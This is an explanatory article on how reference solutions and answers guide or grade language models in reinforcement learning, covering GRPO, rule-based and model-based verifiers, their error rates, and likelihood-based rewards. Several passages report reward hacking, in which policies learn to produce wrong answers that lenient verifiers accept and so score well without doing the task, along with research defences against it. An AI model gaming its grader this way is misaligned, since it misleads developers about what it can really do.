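# Using Reference Solutions to Guide or Grade AI Solutions in Training

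## What is a reference solution, and how does it enter training?

A reference solution is a worked solution, already known to be good, to a problem used to train an AI model. The models discussed here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train such a model on a large amount of general text, then on particular tasks, many of them problems in mathematics, science or programming. They can use reference solutions in this later stage, taken from a textbook, an expert or a stronger model, for example. A reference solution's effect on training depends largely on whether developers give it to the model that attempts the problem, to a second model that teaches the first, or only to the program that grades the attempt.

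A reference answer is only the final result, such as a number or a short phrase, while a reference solution also includes the steps. Many problem collections have answers but no steps, because writing out the steps by hand is expensive. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) store each training example as a prompt, a reference rationale (their name for the steps) and a separate ground-truth answer.

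Other references are less tidy. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses school mathematics problems whose reference answers average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, and often mix reasoning with the results of several sub-questions. Reference answers in GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems, average about one word. A published paper is an even looser reference. It reports a result and one team's way of getting there, but the team was not answering a training question, and another team might reasonably have done the work differently.

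For example, suppose the problem is to count the integers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The reference solution starts from 1,000, subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, and adds back the 100 multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice: 1000 − 500 − 200 + 100 = 400. The reference answer is 400. Another solution uses the fact that a number qualifies exactly when it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so each of the 100 blocks of ten contains four such numbers, for a total of 400. This solution is just as good, though it shares almost no steps with the reference. A flawed attempt may follow the reference closely but leave out the +100 and arrive at 300.

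### Reinforcement learning in plain steps

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a problem several times. The attempts differ because the policy draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A grader then gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a short program, a trained model or a language model with written instructions; one that returns only right or wrong is called a verifier. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. This repeats with other problems.

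This kind of learning is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from attempts produced by its current version. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tests whether this matters. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct solutions, sampled from the frozen starting model in one run and from the model being trained in a second run. The two runs performed similarly at first, but the second run did much better later in training. This is expected, since the frozen model's solutions resemble the policy's own less and less as training proceeds.

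The same work introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of the experiments in this field. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

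Suppose the policy attempts the counting problem eight times. Two attempts reach 400, one by each of the valid routes, and six do not. A verifier gives 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group.

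Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. In the attempt that forgot the +100, the two correct subtractions get −0.58 along with the mistake, because the verifier doesn't grade individual steps. GRPO also has a clipping rule that limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, discourages the policy from drifting far from an earlier frozen copy of itself. The literature calls this copy the "reference model", but it is unrelated to reference solutions.

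Now suppose that none of the eight attempts is right. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula is undefined. Su and colleagues, like others, set all the advantages to zero in this case, so the policy learns nothing from such an all-failure group. It also learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts succeed, but there it had less to learn. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight will be all-failure groups. These groups are therefore most common on hard problems, from which the policy has the most to gain, and much of the interest in showing solutions to models comes from this limitation of right-or-wrong reward.

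### Imitation, guidance and the answer key

The oldest use of a reference solution is as a text to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the optimiser raises the probability of each token in the solution. For the counting problem, training would make "1000 − 500 − 200 + 100" more likely, and the last-digit argument would get no credit, because the policy makes no attempt of its own to score. Imitation gives the policy something to learn from however hard the problem is. But Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* that the solution may be very unlike anything the policy would write, which can make it a poor target.

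A reference can instead serve as a guide. The trainer shows a model some or all of the solution and trains the policy on what that model then writes or predicts. That model may be the policy itself, with a hint or the opening lines of the solution in its prompt, or it may be a teacher, often a copy of the policy. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) examines a setup in which the teacher sees the complete reference solution and the student sees only the question. *MIRROR* (2026), which adapts a model's writing to individual users, gives the teacher the reference and tells the teacher to solve the task in its own way. The teacher then assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in a text that the student has written. The reference alters those probabilities, but the student never has to reproduce it token by token.

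Privileged information is the general name for what the teacher has and the student lacks. It is available during training but not when the model is in use. *AVSD* (2026) counts full solutions, final answers, demonstrations and feedback from an environment as privileged information.

The last way to use a reference solution is as an answer key that only the grader sees. The policy attempts the counting problem with no help, and the grader compares its result with 400. Both valid methods receive full reward, and the answer 300 receives none. Grading against a key therefore allows far more variety in method than imitation does, but it also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. For example, an attempt that miscounts the multiples of 5 as 100 and then forgets the overlap computes 1000 − 500 − 100 = 400 and receives full reward despite both mistakes.

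Wang and colleagues observe that imitation and the answer key are two ends of a scale, which runs from showing the policy the whole reference to showing it none. Training reduces to imitation when the policy sees the whole reference and has nothing left to write. If it sees none of the reference, training reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, and some groups again contain only failed attempts.

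Phan and colleagues built a simulation that puts the same references to each of these uses. The problems are short sequences of decisions. Each hard problem contains four decisions on which the starting policy has no preference for the right choice, and the references are deliberately wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard decision. All tests were run without hints. GRPO with the key alone scored 0.0% on new hard problems, because every attempt failed in nearly every group. Direct training on the references reached only 12.8%, because the policy also learned their errors. When the policy could always see the full rationale, it learned to copy the exposed answer, and fell to the chance level of 1% once the rationale was removed. The successful recipe revealed parts of the reference only after failure, and trained on a guided attempt only if the grader scored it above every unguided one.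 It reached 99.5% with an average of 7.4 accepted attempts per run. These results show more clearly than larger experiments tend to that the same solution can be useless, harmful or decisive depending on where it enters training. However, the researchers who proposed the successful recipe also designed the simulation, and its hard decisions recur from problem to problem, so learning from a few successes can help on many problems. Real problems may not share this structure.

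### Reward without a reference

Many rewards use no reference solution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their sources. People can compare pairs of responses, and developers can train a reward model to predict those preferences. A language model can judge an attempt without a key. Or the trainer can reward the attempts that gave the majority answer. But the majority can be wrong. In the counting problem, if five of eight attempts forget the +100, then 300 is treated as correct and training reinforces the mistake. Su and colleagues argue that judging without a key is also harder, because the judge has to find the first error in the reasoning, while a judge with a key only has to compare two results. How much this matters in practice would have to be measured.

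A grader can also check code by running it against a set of tests. As with an answer key, the verdict comes from outside the policy, but nobody has to supply a reference solution. This method still requires a source of tests, and an incorrect program can pass if the tests are incomplete.

### From STaR to the present

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential method, combined all three uses. The researchers had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, write a rationale and an answer for each question in a training set, then graded the answers against the reference answers and kept the rationales that led to correct ones. They found that progress eventually stopped, because the model got no signal from questions it failed. For those questions, they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for a rationale that led to it, a step they called rationalization. They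 then removed the hint and fine-tuned the original model on all the rationales that had reached the correct answer, with or without the hint, so the model imitated text it had written itself. The cycle was then repeated with the improved model. Zelikman and colleagues also noted that discarding the wrong attempts approximates a standard reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 or 0.

GPT-J trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 68.8% without rationalization and 60.0% when trained to answer directly. On GSM8K the hint raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, probably because it produced usable rationales for only another 0.5% of the training problems, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. As with any answer key, checking only the final answer can let poor reasoning through. A random guess among five options is right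 a fifth of the time, and some of the rationales that passed merely asserted that the chosen option had whatever property the question asked for.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a family of open models with published training recipes, introduced the now-common name for training against checkable outcomes, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a model could learn from an answer key alone. DeepSeek's researchers trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, using GRPO with 16 attempts per question. They rewarded only correct results (a matching final answer in mathematics, passing tests in programming) and proper formatting. They skipped SFT on worked solutions because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would discover. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6%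 to 77.9%.

This training succeeded with reference answers and no reference solutions, partly because the model began at 15.6%. It already solved some problems, so checking its answers against the key produced some rewards, unlike on the hard problems in the simulation by Phan and colleagues. The finished R1 also relied on imitation. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so the researchers first fine-tuned on thousands of examples in a more conversational style. For general requests, which have no answer key, they used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to score well without doing the task well.

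Su and colleagues later extended answer keys beyond mathematics and code to free-form examination questions in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Wang and colleagues and Phan and colleagues use reference solutions to get a training signal from problems that the policy cannot yet solve. Research on teachers with privileged information has also grown quickly. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this research, compares experiments that show the teacher different kinds of information, from bare answers to plans and step-by-step critiques, and rates bare answers as useless or harmful. Yang and colleagues consider a point at which references become scarce because people can no longer write an answer or a test for every task.

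## How is an attempt checked against a known final answer?

Grading the counting problem sounds trivial: the key contains 400, and the grader has to decide whether the attempt also arrived at 400. But an attempt is free text, often several pages of it, and the answer can take many forms. A rule-based verifier, which is an ordinary program, works in four steps:

1. Extract the final answer. The prompt usually tells the policy to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box command in LaTeX (the markup language for typesetting formulas), and the program copies out whatever it finds there.
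2. Normalise it. The program strips spaces, dollar signs and other marks that don't affect the meaning, and rewrites common variants of a notation in one form.
3. Compare it with the reference answer, which the program has normalised in the same way.
4. Return a reward, normally 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The third step can be more or less strict. One verifier that Xin (2026) audits in *Where the Verifier Fails* checks for identical text, then for numbers that differ by at most one part in 10,000, and then uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equivalent.

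Each step can fail. If the policy writes "so there are 400 such integers" but omits the box, a strict extractor finds no answer and the attempt gets 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

### Right answers that do not match

Exact matching rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem with the reference answer 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the rule-based verifier marked it wrong because it wasn't written as a fraction.

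A numerical comparison would have caught that one. Units are harder, since a program has to treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as equal, and accept 45° for π/4 when the question asks for an angle. Answers in words are harder still. Algebra software can't match "the rate falls" at the end of an attempt to "it decreases" in the key.

A correct answer that the verifier rejects is a false negative, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, and took GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. Over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted between 35% and 58% of the correct answers, depending on the verifier. They also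 rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to rejudge 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it doesn't contradict the much lower figure from Huang and colleagues, which is the share of correct answers that the verifiers rejected. If a policy's answers are nearly all correct, most of the few that a good verifier rejects will be correct too.

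Xin tested four verifiers without needing a judge. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores came from two configurations of the same software library, which disagreed on about half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Most of their failures had little to do with mathematics. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of failures, and a full stop after an otherwise acceptable answer could be enough to get it rejected. Real models don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the percentages are not error rates for training, but they suggest that some false negatives would be easy to fix.

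In GRPO, a false negative can make training reduce the probability of a correct solution. Suppose again that two of eight attempts at the counting problem reach 400, but one writes "400 integers" and the verifier rejects it. The other now has an advantage of +2.65, and the rejected attempt gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If the verifier rejects both correct attempts, the group becomes an all-failure group. Xu and colleagues found that such mislabelled groups were common early in training. Their rule-based verifier accepted no attempts in 50% of groups, while the language models accepted none in only 35%, so nearly a third of the apparent all-failure groups contained a success.

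False positives are much rarer with rules, but they occur. The verifier described above has a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which is harmless for small numbers. But if the counting problem ran to 100,000 instead of 1,000, the answer would be 40,000, and the verifier would also accept 40,001. Xin found that the verifier rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more.

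### A language model as the verifier

Developers can give a language model the question, the reference answer and the attempt, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing, instead of adding rules for every notation. The model doesn't have to solve the problem. It can infer from the question that an angle in degrees is acceptable, and recognise a paraphrase.

Su and colleagues built such a verifier for subjects where rules work badly. One of their datasets contains 773,000 school mathematics questions. The other contains 638,000 college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including psychology and chemistry. The exam questions were originally multiple-choice, and the researchers removed the wrong options to leave a question and a free-form reference answer. By their count, only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the exam questions have a single-term numerical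 answer that a rule could check.

The verifier was trained in two stages. First, a policy was trained by reinforcement learning on 40,000 of the questions, with a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judging each attempt. This produced 160,000 attempts with verdicts. The verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model, was then fine-tuned on these to give the same verdicts. Because the attempts came from a policy in the middle of training, they varied in quality and had the untidy formatting that a verifier must handle in practice. The verifier reads only the question, the reference answer and the last line of the attempt, and is instructed to reject anything unclear.

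A verifier of this kind can return either a binary or a soft reward. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to the verdict "correct" and 40% to "incorrect". The binary reward is 1 or 0, depending on which verdict it happens to produce, while the soft reward is 0.6 in both cases. This number measures the verifier's confidence in its verdict. (Other methods reward the policy's own probability of writing the reference answer, which requires no verifier.)

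On the multi-subject questions, a 7B policy trained with the REINFORCE algorithm scored 24.2% with a rule-based reward, 27.3% with the 7B verifier's binary reward and 31.2% with its soft reward. In mathematics, the verifier's two rewards gave nearly equal scores, 62.5% and 62.2%, compared with 57.2% for the rule-based reward. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier is nearly always confident about mathematical answers, which leaves little uncertainty for a soft score to capture. The soft reward's advantage on the multi-subject questions also depended on the training algorithm, falling to about two points with a second algorithm and disappearing with a third.

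The headline claim is a gain of up to 8.0 points over much larger open models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 22.6% on the multi-subject test. But those models had not trained on this examination data, and fine-tuning alone on the reference answers brought the 7B model to 23.1%. The comparison with the rule-based reward is more informative, but the rule was crude. It checked whether the text of the reference answer appeared in the attempt, which rarely happens when the reference is a sentence or longer. Su and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to grade the final tests, so the policy may have partly learned to produce answers that this model marks correct.

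They base their argument that a reference makes judging easier on the agreement between two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa exceeded 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 on the multi-subject questions. But two language models can make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. Agreement with people is better evidence, and Huang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.93 between GPT-4o and two human annotators on 1,000 answers, some of them from general science. These results are strong evidence that capable models can compare an answer with a reference, but they don't establish that a reference makes judging easier, because neither comparison included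 judges who lacked one.

### How accurate are these verifiers?

Many earlier benchmarks for reward models test whether a model can pick the better of two responses. This suits a model of human preferences, but a verifier has to judge each attempt separately, and a grader that ranks every pair correctly could still accept both responses when both are wrong. *VerifyBench* (2025) therefore supplies a question, a reference answer and a single response, and compares the grader's verdict with a human label. The answers are numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short texts. A second, harder set focuses on responses that strong models disagreed about. The best verifier was right on 95.8% of the normal set but only about 72% of the hard one, and small models did considerably worse than large ones. The 2026 version of the benchmark includes better systems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the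 best now lose only about 8 points on the hard items, while general-purpose models still lose about 20.

The same version also tested judges as a source of reward. Judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, but those at 81% or below left it worse than before training.

A language model that seems capable can still be far too lenient as a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compared a language model with a rule-based verifier on 500 problems from MATH. The rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, or 33.6% of the set.

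One sensible response is to use both rules and a language model. In the hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues, a language model checks only the answers that the rules reject. Alone, their 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 72% to 78% of the correct answers, fewer than the rules did, partly because it overthought easy cases. But a policy trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone, though training took 25.7% longer. Xu and colleagues built TinyV on the same plan, and Gupta and Joshi put its gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with about 6% more time per training step. Such modest gains are typical. Another specialised verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, yet it added only 0.8 points when the researchers used it as a reward.

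### Which errors damage training?

Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning tolerates random mistakes surprisingly well. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones. A correct attempt then earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.05. In GRPO, what drives learning is the gap between these averages:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80

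Random errors shrink the gap and slow learning, but the policy still moves in the right direction as long as J is above zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. A 7B model still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Rad and colleagues also found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

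Real verifiers err systematically, rejecting particular notations and accepting particular kinds of wrong answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that a verifier's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to its effect on training, which also depends on how the errors change what the policy learns. An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned their 1.5B verifier on verdicts that matched GPT-4o's, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But during policy training, the reward it gave began to diverge upward from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 iterations, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed.

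Policies can learn to produce responses that a verifier wrongly accepts. Defences have reduced this considerably, at least under the conditions tested so far. Huang and colleagues had better results with a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Li, Wu and Liu, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, fine-tuned a judge on known weaknesses and cut the mean number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 over ten runs. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets, but a search for new weaknesses in the hardened judges still found some that produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. Zhao and colleagues brought the rate for one family of known weaknesses down to 0.1%, though only on a fixed set of responses, with no policy in training that could find other weaknesses.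 Gupta and Joshi found just seven studies that had tested such defences during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

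## Can the model's own probability of the reference answer serve as the reward?

A verifier model takes up memory and time, and a policy can learn to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Several methods avoid a separate verifier by using the policy's own probabilities. The trainer keeps the reasoning from an attempt but replaces the answer with the reference answer. It then runs the policy once over the edited text to get the probability of each token in the reference answer, and turns these probabilities into a reward.

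Suppose one attempt at the counting problem adds back the 100 multiples of 10 and another omits this step. The policy might assign "400" a probability of 0.95 after the first attempt and only 0.02 after the second. The reward doesn't depend on the answers the attempts gave, so nobody has to decide whether "400 integers" matches "400". A graded reward can also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, because the probability of "400" will still differ between wrong attempts.

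### The same goal as right-or-wrong reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive a reward of this kind, VeriFree, from ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the answer that the policy writes and y* the reference answer. If y* is the only string that counts as correct, the expected right-or-wrong reward is

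J = E_z [ Σ_y p(y | x, z) · 1{y = y*} ] = E_z [ p(y* | x, z) ]

The indicator 1{y = y*} equals 1 when the answer is the reference and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to the probability of the reference answer. Raising that probability on average is therefore the same as raising expected accuracy.

The estimate of that goal becomes less noisy, though. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the policy would write 400 with probability 0.6. A verifier scores one sampled answer, so the same reasoning earns 1 on 60% of occasions and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. VeriFree gives it 0.6 every time. In general,

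variance with a verifier = variance between pieces of reasoning + average variance from sampling the answer

VeriFree keeps the first term and removes the second, which can't be negative. Zhou and colleagues prove the same inequality for the gradient, the direction in which the optimiser moves the parameters. The benefit may be small where the reasoning nearly determines the answer, as in much of mathematics, because the probability is then close to 0 or 1 and sampling the answer adds little noise.

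The policy produces z with probability p(z | x) and then y* with probability p(y* | x, z). Applying the product rule to these two factors splits the gradient into two parts:

∇J = E_z [ p(y* | x, z) · ∇log p(z | x) + p(y* | x, z) · ∇log p(y* | x, z) ]

The first part trains the reasoning, with the probability of the reference answer as its reward. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, weighted by the same probability. This weight matters when the reasoning is bad. If the reasoning in an attempt leads to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, unweighted fine-tuning would train the policy to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree gives this example almost no weight, because 6 is improbable after that reasoning.

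In the first part, Zhou and colleagues subtract from each attempt's reward the mean reward of the other attempts at the same question. Without this step, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was more than three points lower. They also have to cut the text at a clean token boundary, because swapping in a new answer can change how the neighbouring characters divide into tokens. Training was unstable when they didn't do this.

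### Averaging over the tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a single unlikely token can bring VeriFree's reward close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead. For token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the product is about 0.04 and the mean about 0.62. If the last probability falls to 0.005, the product shrinks tenfold but the mean only drops to 0.60.

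Whether this leniency is good depends on the unlikely token. If it is an unusual synonym, 0.62 is the fairer score. But if it is the "not" in "is not deterministic", reasoning that points to the opposite answer still earns 0.62. The mean is also no longer the probability of answering correctly, so VeriFree's derivation doesn't apply to it. The method still works because training compares attempts at the same question, and reasoning that made "not" likely would score higher.

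Yu and colleagues checked this ranking against human labels on 50 general questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a trained 1.5B-parameter verifier scored 0.69. The mean probability did better than both, even with a model of only 0.5B parameters.

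The geometric mean lies between the two, at about 0.34 in the example. Its inverse, about 2.9, is the perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. NOVER, another method from 2025, bases its reward on perplexity. Xiao, Xu and Cao explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) that NOVER normalises for length so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

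RLPR has two further steps. The first limits the reward on questions that the policy can answer without reasoning. The trainer measures the mean probability of the reference answer without any reasoning, subtracts it from the score and sets any negative result to zero. If the answer scores 0.62 with reasoning and 0.50 without it, the reward is 0.12. If the answer already scores 0.95 without reasoning, the reward can be at most 0.05.

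In a group-relative method such as GRPO, this subtraction takes the same amount from every attempt at a question, which by itself leaves the advantages unchanged. It can affect them only when some rewards fall below zero and are clipped to 0, so that reasoning that did slight harm gets the same reward as reasoning that did great harm.

The second step is a filter that drops questions on which all the attempts receive similar rewards, mostly because the questions are far too easy or far too hard. The threshold follows a running average, because the spread of rewards changes during training. Without the filter, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4% to 52.5%. Without the subtraction, it fell to 52.7%.

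Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered accuracy far more, to 33.5%, which is below the 41.4% the model scored before training. VeriFree also uses that likelihood but doesn't collapse, probably in part because Zhou and colleagues trained it only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens.

### Results against trained verifiers

Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from the 1.5B verifier. The table gives accuracy in percent on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

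| Model | MMLU-Pro, verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree | GPQA-Diamond, verifier | GPQA-Diamond, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 47.0 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| 4B | 63.0 | 63.5 | 34.3 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| 8B | 65.9 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

Both rewards greatly improved the models, including the 4B model, which started at 47.2% on MMLU-Pro. The differences between the rewards were much smaller, at most 1.3 points on the two large benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has only about 200 questions, and when Zhou and colleagues averaged four samples per question, the 4B model's two-point deficit shrank to half a point.

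Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6% with RLPR and to 52.6% with a rule-based reward on the same questions. General Reasoner, a model trained with the 1.5B verifier, scored 52.0%. RLPR also beat the rule-based reward on an 8B Llama model (42.3% against 38.5%) and on a small Gemma model (26.0% against 25.3%).

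VeriFree looks weaker in other researchers' tests. In the rerun by Yu and colleagues, it averaged 49.4%, below General Reasoner. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general questions and got an average of 44.9% with VeriFree, 47.7% with the trained verifier and 46.5% with plain exact matching. The order was the same for the 8B model. Both groups were proposing a rival method and may have tuned VeriFree less carefully than its inventors did. Xiao and colleagues also don't mention limiting the length of the training answers. Still, these results make it hard to believe that VeriFree reliably beats a trained verifier. VeriFree may not save computation either, since Xiao and colleagues measured 58.7 hours of training with it and 57.5 with the verifier.

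### Crediting individual tokens

In all of these methods, every token in a piece of reasoning shares the same reward. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) tries to credit tokens individually. Its basic reward is the log-probability of the reference answer. The method then adds the reference answer to the prompt and measures the probability that the current policy assigns to each token of the reasoning it has already written. It compares this with the token's probability under a frozen copy of the original model, without the answer in the prompt. In a correct attempt at the counting problem, "+ 100" might become more likely once the prompt contains 400, and it would then receive extra credit.

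The adjustments average to zero across the tokens in each attempt. Piao and Park cap extreme values and limit every adjustment to a tenth of the attempt's advantage. If an attempt's advantage is 1.0, each token's advantage stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so the adjustments can't make a good attempt count as a bad one, or the reverse.

The limits turned out to be essential. The tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and two groups of benchmarks, seven in mathematics and science and four in general knowledge and reasoning:

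| Reward | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Right or wrong | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability only | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Log-probability, unlimited token credit | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The log-probability reward beat right-or-wrong reward on all four general benchmarks, which supports the basic idea of VeriFree and RLPR, although Piao and Park didn't rerun either method. The evidence for token credit is weaker. More than half of its gain in mathematics and science comes from one competition test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. Each question is worth 2.5 points, so the rise amounts to four questions. When Piao and Park halved, doubled or quadrupled the strength of the adjustments, the general average fell to 35.0% or less, below the score without token credit. They also acknowledge that the signal may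 favour words that merely give the answer away.

### Several correct phrasings

VeriFree's derivation assumes that only one string is correct, which is often false. Xiao and colleagues give the example question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", whose reference answer is "No". Sixteen attempts produced ten different wordings, most of them full sentences such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Suppose that after sound reasoning the policy would write "No" with probability 0.3 and a correct full sentence with probability 0.6. VeriFree would give the reasoning a reward of 0.3, while a perfect equivalence judge would give it 0.9 on average.

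This need not distort training. If every attempt at the question loses about the same share of its reward, the better attempts still get higher rewards. The fine-tuning part of the gradient also moves the policy towards the reference's wording, so the lost share should shrink. The bigger problem is when the solution method determines how the answer is written. A solution worked in decimals leads naturally to 1.6 and one worked in fractions to 8/5. If the reference answer is 8/5, the reward favours working in fractions, though both solutions are right.

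Zhou and colleagues tested how much relying on a single reference answer reduces accuracy in mathematics. They collected equivalent correct answers for each training question and used the whole set to train a 1.7B model. Accuracy improved only slightly. But mathematical answers vary less than answers in words, so this result is weak evidence about law or medicine.

The reward that Xiao and colleagues propose takes account of the answer each attempt gave. To score an answer, it averages the probability of the reference answer over all the attempts at the question, giving more weight to attempts after which the policy would probably have written the answer being scored. All ten wordings of "No" earned a positive reward. Average scores were 48.7% for the 4B model and 52.3% for the 8B model, slightly above the trained verifier's 47.7% and 51.8%, but training the 4B model took 67.4 hours. The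 reward also gives credit for near misses, such as 0.31 for answering 13 when the correct answer was 14. That is dubious in a counting problem, where a number can be close to the right one by accident.

### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

Long reference answers are a more serious limitation. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion, and VeriFree's reward is practically zero for every attempt. Taking the logarithm solves this numerical problem by turning the product into a sum, here about −21. An improvement from 0.001 to 0.01 then counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1.

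*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on short mathematical answers and on long texts, including proofs. On short answers, they all worked about as well as right-or-wrong reward when the policy always chose its most likely token. When it sampled at random, log-probability did worse. On the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.7% with log-probability and 41.4% with either VeriFree's reward or right-or-wrong reward. This is probably because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the policy learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers.

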